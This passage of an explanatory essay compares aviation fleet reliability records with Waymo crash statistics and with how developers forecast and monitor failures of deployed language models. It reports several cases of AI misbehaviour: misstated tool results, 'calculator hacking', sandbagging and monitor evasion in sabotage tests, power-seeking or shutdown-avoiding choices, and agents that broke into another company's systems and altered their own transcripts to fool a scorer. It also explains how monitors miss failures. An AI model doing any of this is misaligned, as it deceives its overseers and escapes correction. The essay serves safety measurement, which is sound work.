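For a part fitted twice on each aircraft, 400 removals in 10 million flight hours average one per 50,000 unit-hours. Mechanics sometimes remove a part that turns out to work, so the published data would need to separate confirmed failures from mistaken removals.

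With these data, analysts could check predicted failure rates that are too low to check one at a time. Suppose a type has 100 hazardous failure conditions, each predicted at 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. In 10 million hours, each should occur about once, which is too few events to show whether any one prediction is right. Together they should occur about 100 times, and the total would usually fall between 80 and 120 if the predictions were accurate. A total of 300 would mean that the predictions were three times too low on average. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly 10 million hours in about three years.

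Regulators could also learn from how the events were distributed. If most of the 100 conditions never happened and three accounted for nearly all the events, the assessment would contain a few large errors, as the 787's did. They could then look for what the three had in common, such as a new technology or a failure rate borrowed from another industry.

Failure modes that the original assessment omitted would need a separate count, because a comparison limited to predicted rates would miss them. For every serious event, a reviewer would check whether the assessment included the failure and its actual effect. If five of 50 events had no match, that would suggest the assessment had missed about a tenth of the serious events common enough for the fleet to experience. This count would have included the Boston battery fire and the worn jackscrew threads.

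## Driverless cars as an early test outside aviation

Airlines and manufacturers publish too little about flight hours and failures for outsiders to check an airliner's predicted failure rates. Driverless cars come closer than any other AI system to providing the data for such a check. Thousands of cars run much the same software, and each mile is easy to count. A crash usually leaves damage and witnesses, and often a police report, so it would be hard for a company to hide. In the United States, companies must also report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

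Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which the automated system was operating within 30 seconds of the impact. At first, companies had to report any physical contact, but in June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold closer to the one for police reports. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger point out in *Rise of the machines* (2026) that the order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive. Only Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes enough mileage for outsiders to calculate a crash rate.

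Driverless cars have no equivalent of the one-in-a-billion limit. Researchers usually ask instead whether the cars crash less often than human drivers do on the same roads.

### Waymo has passed 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to match human drivers on deaths. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the 3/T rule gives

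3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles

without a death, at 95% confidence. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need 12½ years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Paddock told GlobalSpec that the most any developer had then logged was about 1.3 million miles. She and Kalra concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe, and that regulation would have to adapt as evidence came in.

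Their arithmetic still holds, but the miles now come from a commercial taxi service. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as saying it drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, the total would reach about 350 million by mid-November.

The 275-million-mile requirement applies only if there are no fatal crashes. One fatal crash raises it to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million.

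The death rate of human drivers is also a much easier target than the aviation limit. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 270 times the highest rate allowed for a catastrophic failure condition, 10⁻⁹ per hour. Waymo's fleet would need about 360 years at its present mileage to demonstrate that lower rate.

### Crash rates against human drivers

The latest peer-reviewed comparison is by Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. They found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than among human drivers and, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

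Waymo has since applied the same method to its 271.3 million miles. It counts its own crashes from the reports it files with NHTSA. It calculates the human crash rate by dividing the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles driven in the same counties, leaving out freeways. Because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods, it gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. About a third of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human drivers' injury crash rate to allow for them.

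| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The first, second and last rows use counts calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The ranges account for random variation in Waymo's crash counts but not for errors in the human benchmark.

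Teoh and his colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. Their study, submitted to a journal, covers about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They handled reporting by reading the account of each crash and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, rather than by adjusting the human figures. Only 22% of the crashes in their sample, which included other companies' cars, passed or possibly passed that test.

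By this standard Waymo had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million miles for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with non-fatal injuries it is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). The results varied by crash type and city. Waymo's cars rarely ran into the vehicle ahead, but other drivers ran into them only 40% less often than they ran into human-driven cars, and the interval for that result includes no difference. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it had driven few miles.

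### Disputes over the human benchmark

Waymo and the IIHS both find that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but their benchmarks differ widely. Waymo expects human drivers to have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on its routes, while the IIHS figure is 1.49. In San Francisco the two figures are 6.71 and 1.27. The benchmarks differ partly because Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and partly because the IIHS covers whole urban areas, including quiet suburbs. Waymo's own injury crash rate, 0.67, is 82% below its benchmark and 55% below the IIHS's. The cars therefore look safer than the average driver on either benchmark, but the 82% figure depends heavily on how Waymo adjusts the data.

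Some critics object to using the average driver as a standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and cars without modern safety equipment. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that such comparisons mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles partly counters this argument. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than recent cars with modern driver assistance, and 92% fewer than all cars. Emergency braking also mainly prevents rear-end collisions, while Waymo's largest reductions are at intersections. There is no good crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because no one records how many miles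 they drive. The IIHS researchers accept the average as a useful baseline, but add that beating it does not make a fleet "safe".

Empty cars also affect the comparison because fewer people can be hurt in a crash. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS's sample had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the share of crashes that injured someone for driverless cars, mostly Waymo's, and human-driven ones. Leaving out the empty driverless cars shrank the difference by about 42%. Waymo's 82% reduction in crashes that deployed an airbag suggests that empty cars explain only part of its advantage, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

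Jang also found problems in the federal reports. They include 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Companies retrieve any car that cannot resume driving itself, so towing is a poor measure of severity. The companies also write the accounts of their own crashes. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but a language model that Jang used to read the companies' accounts identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them.

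These difficulties make it hard to extend the results beyond Waymo. Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Infobae that company safety dashboards can act as public relations and play down unusual failures. IIHS president David Harkey said that current data collection was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Deaths are still too rare

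Injury crashes and airbag deployments are now common enough to test, even in single cities. Serious-injury crashes can also be tested, although Waymo has had only about three, because testing depends on the number of crashes predicted by the human benchmark, which is 58.

Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistical test of fatal crashes, and it counts them together with serious injuries. For comparison, human drivers in those areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in the IIHS data, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about twice Kalra and Paddock's rate, partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each car.

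At that rate, human drivers would have had one fatal crash in the 50 million miles that the IIHS studied. Waymo had none, but there was a 33% chance of that even if its cars were no safer than human drivers. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have had about six. Waymo had at most three, if its count of serious crashes is complete. If its cars were no safer, there would be a 15% chance of three or fewer and a less than 2% chance of one or none, so whether the data show that Waymo is safer depends on one or two crashes. At Waymo's present mileage, human drivers would have four or five more fatal crashes each year, so a usable test is probably only a year or two away.

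### The school bus recall

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into reports that Waymo cars were driving past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta another six. In one, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo updated the software on all affected cars by 17 November and recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December.

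Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Crash reports would therefore have missed the fault, and the evidence came from video and the schools. Waymo also corrected its whole fleet quickly, before it filed the recall.

Waymo's software update may not have worked. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of the recall, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Opening a review does not mean NHTSA has found that the update failed. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The software may not be the only cause of the incidents. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* describes a car that stopped behind a school bus in January 2026 and moved off after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present.

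Incident counts alone cannot show whether the rate of violations fell. Waymo has probably driven somewhat more miles since the update than before it, so if reporting was equally complete throughout, the rate per mile fell little, if at all. But schools and journalists were watching much more closely after October 2025, which would make the later count more complete. The rate should also be measured per stopped school bus encountered rather than per mile, and Waymo's published data do not include the number of encounters.

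### Software that changes as the miles add up

The 271 million miles combine all of Waymo's software and hardware versions. Waymo says it pools them because dividing the miles would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse. It adds that recent miles dominate the total, and that studies of other safety technologies pool different manufacturers' products. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the effect of the service so far, but the result is weaker evidence about the version now on the road, just as an engine's record is weaker evidence about its derivative.

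If Waymo changed its software every four weeks, each version would drive about 16 million miles and have about 11 injury crashes at the current rate. A version that doubled that rate would have about 21, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the change about 86% of the time. A version with no serious-injury crashes over that distance would have an upper bound of 0.19 per million miles, barely below the human rate of 0.21. Human drivers would average only about a third of a fatal crash over the same distance, so the data could not show whether the version was safer or more dangerous than they are in fatal crashes.

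Evidence gathered before release has to support the claim about deaths. Waymo assesses each new version against its own acceptance criteria, then uses the crash record to check whether that process works. Salako and Zhao have applied conservative Bayesian inference to driverless cars to combine the two kinds of evidence.

### What other AI systems could copy

Other AI developers could copy parts of this arrangement by counting minor failures that occur often enough to measure and publishing those counts with the amount of use. Regulators could require reports in a standard form and recheck failure counts after each correction. Developers could also compare their systems with people doing the same work under the same conditions, as Waymo does by matching its benchmark to its routes.

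The crash record owes much of its reliability to the physical setting. An odometer gives an undisputed measure of use. The harm is visible at once, and the other driver, the police and the insurer can all contradict the company's account. States have also recorded human crashes and mileage for decades, providing a benchmark that few other kinds of work have. Even on the road, failures that don't cause a collision are recorded only if somebody notices them.

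Thousands of cars on different streets provide nearly independent evidence, as airliners in different weather do, except when something affects many of them at once. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at traffic lights that had lost power, according to HeadTopics. At least 63 had to be retrieved by hand, and one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes.

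## The case that monitoring deployed AI models can check predicted failure rates

Use of chatbots and coding agents can't be measured in miles, but people use them far more than they use driverless taxis. Language models, the programs behind these products, process billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). By the 3/T rule, a model that handled a billion queries a day would need three days without a failure to show that it fails less than once in a billion queries. The example fleet of 1,000 airliners would need about 860 failure-free years to show the same rate per flight hour.

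This comparison assumes that the developer notices every failure, but in practice finding failures is harder than accumulating use. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has forecast how often its new models would misbehave and checked some of those forecasts against real conversations.

### What developers log and count

Deployment telemetry is the data an AI developer collects on how its system behaves in real use. A chatbot's log contains the user's messages and the model's replies. For an agent, which is a model that can run commands, browse the web or edit files to finish a task, the log also contains each action and its result. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the developer can log this "chain of thought" even if users never see it.

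People cannot read billions of conversations, so developers use another language model to look for failures. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents assigns each suspicious action a severity from 0 to 4. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Severity 4 means the behaviour seems to be part of a broader plan against the user's or developer's wishes. Unlike aviation's classes, which describe the effect of a failure, this scale describes conduct, so a severity 3 action may do no damage.

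A failure rate also needs a measure of use, and the options suit different products.

| Unit of use | Suits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reply, or "turn" | Chatbots | Misses harm that builds up over a long conversation |
| Conversation or session | Chatbots | Some last one reply and others hundreds |
| Task | Agents with a defined job | Some take seconds and others hours |
| Agent-hour | Agents that work for long periods | A faster model does more in each hour |

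Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a file once in 10,000 agent-hours. That is one deletion in 100,000 tasks if the average task takes six minutes, but one in 2,000 if it takes five hours. The rate per task can change with task length even if the agent stays the same, as with landing gear on short and long routes.

Engine data became useful because shutdowns of a single engine were common enough to count and usually harmless. Language models also often fail in minor ways. For example, in simulated coding work, OpenAI's monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra at severity 1 or 2 in 13.6% of tasks.

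A developer that runs its models on its own computers can log every use directly, whereas an engine maker relies on airlines to report. The developer can also run a new model on last month's conversations, but nobody can repeat last year's flights with a new engine.

### Forecasts checked against real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used replays to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model checked the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share that showed it was the forecast. They adapted their categories of deceptive behaviour from a December 2025 OpenAI post on production evaluations. After release, they ran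 the same grader on real conversations with the new model to check the forecasts.

The main test covered 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026. The observed rates came from about 700,000 conversations held one to three weeks after release. The table shows ten of them, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Earlier model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Size of error |
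|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4× |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
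| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× |
| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× |
| Passing off a calculation as a web search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

Eleven of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the observed rate. The other nine were too low, which is the dangerous direction for a safety forecast. Only one forecast was off by more than a factor of four, whereas Boeing's predicted failure rate for the 787's battery was off by a factor of almost 400. The replays also predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2.

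The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for the answer. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Most of the error came from differences between the replay software and the system that served users. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5×. Like the nail test on the 787's battery, the test had left out a condition of use. Williams and colleagues say they have since corrected the suspected cause.

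OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of 1.5× and describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning recorded in advance. But Williams and colleagues registered two sets of forecasts. They registered the first on 6 March, before release. They then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, weeks after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Registering the second set before seeing the outcomes protects against fitting the forecasts to the results, but OpenAI could not have used those forecasts to decide on the release.

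The simplest alternative to replays is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Replays were closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better overall on a score that penalises forecasts for making the observed counts improbable. They did better on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5×. A developer cannot know in advance which behaviours will change that much, but it can investigate when replays predict a large change.

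Replays had a clearer advantage over OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three model releases, both methods covered 13 cases in which a behaviour changed by a large amount. Replays predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

These results cover only part of OpenAI's traffic, because Williams and colleagues left out business customers, temporary chats, coding agents, conversations with attachments, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Rates also changed while a model was in service. For a typical behaviour, they varied more between weeks than from one model to the next, possibly in part because OpenAI adjusted its instructions to the models.

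### Failures that nobody has listed

A forecast covers only the behaviours on its list, as Boeing's fault tree covered only the battery fires its engineers had considered. Williams and colleagues therefore also had an automated system search the conversations for new kinds of deceptive or otherwise misaligned behaviour. In a retrospective test, this search found calculator hacking in replays of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. That is encouraging, but the behaviour was fairly common, so the test is weak evidence that the search can find rare ones.

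The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's conversations. To estimate how common an undiscovered behaviour could still be, Williams and colleagues assumed that the search always notices a behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour that occurs 2.9 times per 100,000 replies should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If up to ten behaviours occurred at or above this rate, the chance of missing any of them was at most 5%. If the search recognised only half of the examples, the 2.9 per 100,000 threshold would double.

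Replaying more conversations would extend the method to rarer behaviours, up to a point. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure anything that happened less often than once in 200,000 messages.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they act on files and websites that have since changed, and an untested model could do real damage. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the agent's tools, giving it a copy of the code from that time and records of past tool responses. A judge model chose the imitation over the real record 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model lacked the code and records, the judge chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. When GPT-5.4 replayed coding work by OpenAI employees, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the original work.

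Outsiders do not have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75× to 2.44×. At that accuracy, an outside auditor could still notice a large error in a developer's forecast, but would need the developer's data to learn the observed rate.

### Using near-failures to forecast rare ones

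Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to forecast language model failures. A model can give different answers to the same query, so each query has some probability of producing a harmful answer. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but researchers can measure them before any harmful answer appears, much as mechanics can measure a crack before the part breaks.

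The method tracks how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. In an invented example, the riskiest 1 in 100 queries each have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to keep shrinking by roughly the same proportion with each tenfold increase in queries. In this example, it would be about 2.7 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 1.8 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. A query in that last group would produce the instructions about once in 60 attempts, although a test of 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failures.

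In formal terms, if Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n reaches, then

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. The researchers estimated them from the ten highest probabilities in each test.

The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 queries, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, while a simpler statistical model did so in 72%, so the method erred more often on the cautious side.

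The researchers also forecast how often Claude would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. Their predictions of how many system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead it to choose such an option were typically off by about a factor of ten.

The experiments involved no real users. Jones and colleagues drew the "deployment" queries from the same computer-generated set as the test queries, and in most of the misuse experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. Real attackers change their queries when one fails. The forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the tests, far fewer than a billion a day.

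A forecast that is off by a factor of ten would be poor for an engine's shutdown rate, which regulators limit to within a factor of two. A forecast that rough is more useful for a failure that has not yet been recorded, especially as a warning that heavier use will probably produce one. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during service to estimate how much longer a model can run at low risk.

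### Rates in system cards

OpenAI has started to include replay forecasts in its system cards. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and its card for GPT-6 Astra contain the following figures, alongside one observed rate from Williams and colleagues.

| Model | Failure | Rate | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Harassing content | 63 per 100,000 replies | Observed in use |
| GPT-5.5 | Harassing content | 56 per 100,000 replies | Replay forecast |
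| GPT-5.5 | Severity 3, coding agent | About 10 per 100,000 replays | Replay of employees' work |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Severity 3 or above, coding agent | 135 per 100,000 tasks | Replay of employees' work |
| GPT-6 Astra | Severity 3 or above, coding agent | 63 per 100,000 tasks | Replay of employees' work |

The last two rows are a sound comparison because both models attempted the same 54,218 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags and GPT-6 Astra received 34, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Comparing them with the GPT-5.5 row is much less reliable, because between the two cards OpenAI increased the number of categories it tracked from six to 11 and replayed a different set of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 13 times that of GPT-5.5, but the cards don't show how much of the increase was due to the model. Engine shutdown rates avoid this problem because regulators have kept one definition.

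OpenAI calls its forecasts experimental and says that some have significant biases. The forecasts cover only the model, and separate safeguards block some harmful replies, so OpenAI expects users to see fewer harmful replies than the forecasts imply. It presents the coding results mainly as evidence about its own internal use, because its customers do different work.

A flag is also less certain evidence of a failure than an engine shutdown, because another model assigns it. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI warns that its process for removing personal details may have caused the grader to label accurate statements as invented.

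Except for the GPT-5.4 figure, these rates are simulated, so they correspond to a manufacturer's predictions rather than a fleet record. OpenAI says it monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra in which the model operates tools, so it could now collect the equivalent of a fleet record. If it published the flags from that monitoring and the amount of use, outsiders could check the forecast.

### What a missed failure does to the bound

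Suppose a developer monitors 10 million sessions and confirms no serious failure. If the true rate is λ per session and the monitoring catches a share d of failures, the developer will confirm failures at a rate of dλ. If it confirms none in N sessions, the 3/T rule gives a 95% upper confidence bound of

λ ≤ 3 ÷ (d × N)

If monitoring catches half of the failures, the bound is 3 ÷ (0.5 × 10 million), or six failures per 10 million sessions. A lower catch rate gives a higher bound.

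| Share of failures caught | Upper bound, failures per 10 million sessions | Clean sessions needed to show 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 30 million |
| 90% | 3.3 | 33 million |
| 50% | 6 | 60 million |
| 10% | 30 | 300 million |
| 1% | 300 | 3 billion |

A mediocre detector is therefore acceptable if its catch rate is known, since a large developer can make up for it with more sessions. The catch rate has to cover every step. If the developer checks one session in ten, the monitor flags 80% of the failures in those sessions, and reviewers recognise 90% of the flagged failures, the overall catch rate is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 7.2%. The bound is then 42 in 10 million.

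Reviewers also have to deal with every flag. If the monitor flagged tasks as often as it flagged GPT-6 Astra's simulated tasks, 10 million tasks would produce about 6,300 flags at severity 3 or above.

OpenAI has measured part of the catch rate for its coding monitor. On 21 real internal transcripts that staff had rated severity 3, the monitor rated them at least that severe 97.6% of the time. Even a perfect score on 21 transcripts would be compatible with a true catch rate of 87%. The test also covered only failures that somebody had already found.

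To estimate how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar kind of failure, OpenAI removed each category in turn from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at severity 2 or above, but it rated fewer than half of them at severity 3. At the time, people mainly reviewed flags at severity 3 and 4, so half is a realistic, perhaps generous, estimate of the catch rate for a new kind of failure under that arrangement. OpenAI was developing a way to bring unusual cases at lower severities to reviewers, which could raise the catch rate considerably with little extra effort.

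Averaging the monitor's catch rate across different kinds of failure can hide a high rate of one kind. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of one kind and 5% of another. If the two kinds were equally common in the developer's tests, the measured catch rate would be 50% and the bound on the failure rate would appear to be six in 10 million. But the second kind could occur at a rate as high as 60 in 10 million without causing a confirmed failure.

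The catch rate d can also fall from one model to the next. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than that of earlier models. The model also managed to underperform unnoticed when told to, and it evaded the internal monitors on some sabotage tasks. These were deliberate tests, not ordinary use. But for a failure that looks like an honest mistake, d may be close to zero, and no number of sessions would then give a useful bound on the failure rate.

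### Earning wider access

Regulators let twin-engine airliners fly farther from airports as their engine shutdown rates fell. An AI developer or regulator could similarly allow an agent more independence as its record improves. In a hypothetical scheme, each step has a limit on confirmed severity 3 failures.

| What the agent may do | Highest failure rate | Failure-free tasks needed if monitoring catches half |
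|---|---|---|
| Act only after a person approves each risky step | No limit | None |
| Work alone for up to an hour | 1 in 1,000 tasks | 6,000 |
| Work alone for up to a day | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 60,000 |
| Work alone with access to critical systems | 1 in 100,000 tasks | 600,000 |

How much unsupervised work GPT-6 Astra's simulated coding record would support depends on the monitor's accuracy. The monitor raised 34 flags in 54,218 tasks. If every flag was correct and it missed nothing, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.8 per 1,000 tasks, which would be within the limit for letting the agent work alone for an hour. If the monitor caught only half of the failures, the bound would be 1.7 per 1,000, and the agent would still need approval for each risky step.

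A developer could estimate how often an AI agent causes harm with a calculation like the ETOPS formula, multiplying the rate of dangerous attempts by the chance that safeguards fail to stop one. If an agent makes such an attempt in six tasks out of 10,000 and the safeguards miss one attempt in 1,000, harm occurs in six tasks out of 10 million. The developer could measure the first rate from telemetry and the second by planting dangerous actions and counting how many the safeguards miss. As with two engines, the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, which they would not be if the agent hid its reasoning when it misbehaved.

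Parts of this approach already exist. OpenAI restricted internal use of GPT-6 Astra for an initial period and required it to pass alignment tests before making it widely available to employees as a coding agent. The model's system card doesn't state the number of tasks or the failure rate that ended the restricted period. Both figures are public in the equivalent ETOPS rules.

A measured record could also support a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. The developer would state in advance which rate the argument relies on and what result would invalidate it. The developer could then use Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's method for introducing new systems in stages to set how much use to allow before the next review. This approach would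 work best with a slow rollout, since a model that reaches millions of users on its first day gets most of its exposure before anyone has examined the record.

### What developers have to report

Existing AI laws would supply only part of the data for such a scheme. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU's AI Act both require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The governance framework OpenAI wrote to comply with them focuses on catastrophic and "systemic" risks. It covers OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, internal use in which a model might get around human oversight.

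Incident reports of this kind are closer to accident reports than to the monthly ETOPS reports, which include harmless shutdowns and the hours flown. A regulator cannot calculate a failure rate from the incident reports, or from the US crash reports for driverless cars, without knowing how much the systems were used.

An equivalent monthly report for a language model would list the sessions, tasks and agent-hours for each version, with the confirmed failures at each severity. It would also need to include the share of use the developer monitored and how many planted failures the monitor caught. Engine makers don't need that last figure because a crew is almost certain to notice when an engine stops.

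## The case that AI deployment lacks what makes fleet records informative

When an engine stops, the crew knows within seconds, mechanics can examine it afterwards, and the airline has a log of the hours it ran. Regulators can therefore base approvals on shutdown rates. Language models are used far more than airliners, but the extra use adds little information if failures are hard to recognise or the system keeps changing. Engine data meets six conditions reasonably well, and AI deployment has trouble with all of them.

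| Condition | Engines | AI models in use |
|---|---|---|
| Unmistakable failure | A shutdown is obvious, and rules define it | Usually another model has to recognise the failure |
| Stable design | A type flies for decades | Developers release a new model every few months |
| Stable conditions of use | Every flight has a take-off, cruise and landing | Users keep finding new tasks, and some attack the system |
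| Nearly independent failures | Two engines usually fail for unrelated reasons | Copies share every weakness and can influence one another |
| Observable precursors | Crews survive nearly every single shutdown, so regulators can count them | Minor misbehaviour is common, but nobody knows how often it leads to a disaster |
| Data that outsiders can check | Airlines and manufacturers both report to regulators | The developer holds nearly all the data |

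Engines don't meet the conditions perfectly, since the best-known losses of all thrust came from causes that affected every engine. The dispute is about whether AI developers can meet the conditions closely enough for their records to be useful.

### How much the detectors miss

OpenAI's own tests showed that its coding monitor recognises familiar kinds of failure better than unfamiliar ones. There is also some evidence from outside such tests. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through cybersecurity exercises broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

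OpenAI let three outside researchers study the record for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three could not read everything in six days, so they used language models to search and sort it.

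Some agents had altered their own transcripts, which an engine cannot do to the log of its own shutdown. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts, and they looked for ways to make the record show one action while the computer performed another. The researchers' classifier found this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the alterations the researchers saw were small trials, but the classifier missed some they already knew about, and they could not rule out more skilful ones.

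The results also depended on the counting rule. The classifier found that at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in altering their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Greenblatt later wrote that the AI agents' analyses were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the report itself also describes the AI analysis as unreliable.

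Nobody therefore knows what share of harmful behaviour current detectors find in real use. Developers could estimate it by having people search the same sessions as the monitor, without seeing its results. Suppose the monitor finds 80 failures and the reviewers find 50, 40 of which the monitor also found. The monitor then caught 80% of the reviewers' failures. If it caught the same share of all failures, there were about 100 in total, including about ten that neither found.

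This estimate is right only if the monitor and the reviewers miss different failures. If both miss failures that look like honest mistakes, the overlap will be large and the estimated total too low. The monitor may also share weaknesses with the model it watches. Wijk and colleagues ran their searches with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models whose agents they were investigating. They attributed the missed cases mostly to the complexity of the alterations, and there is no evidence that using the same model caused the misses.

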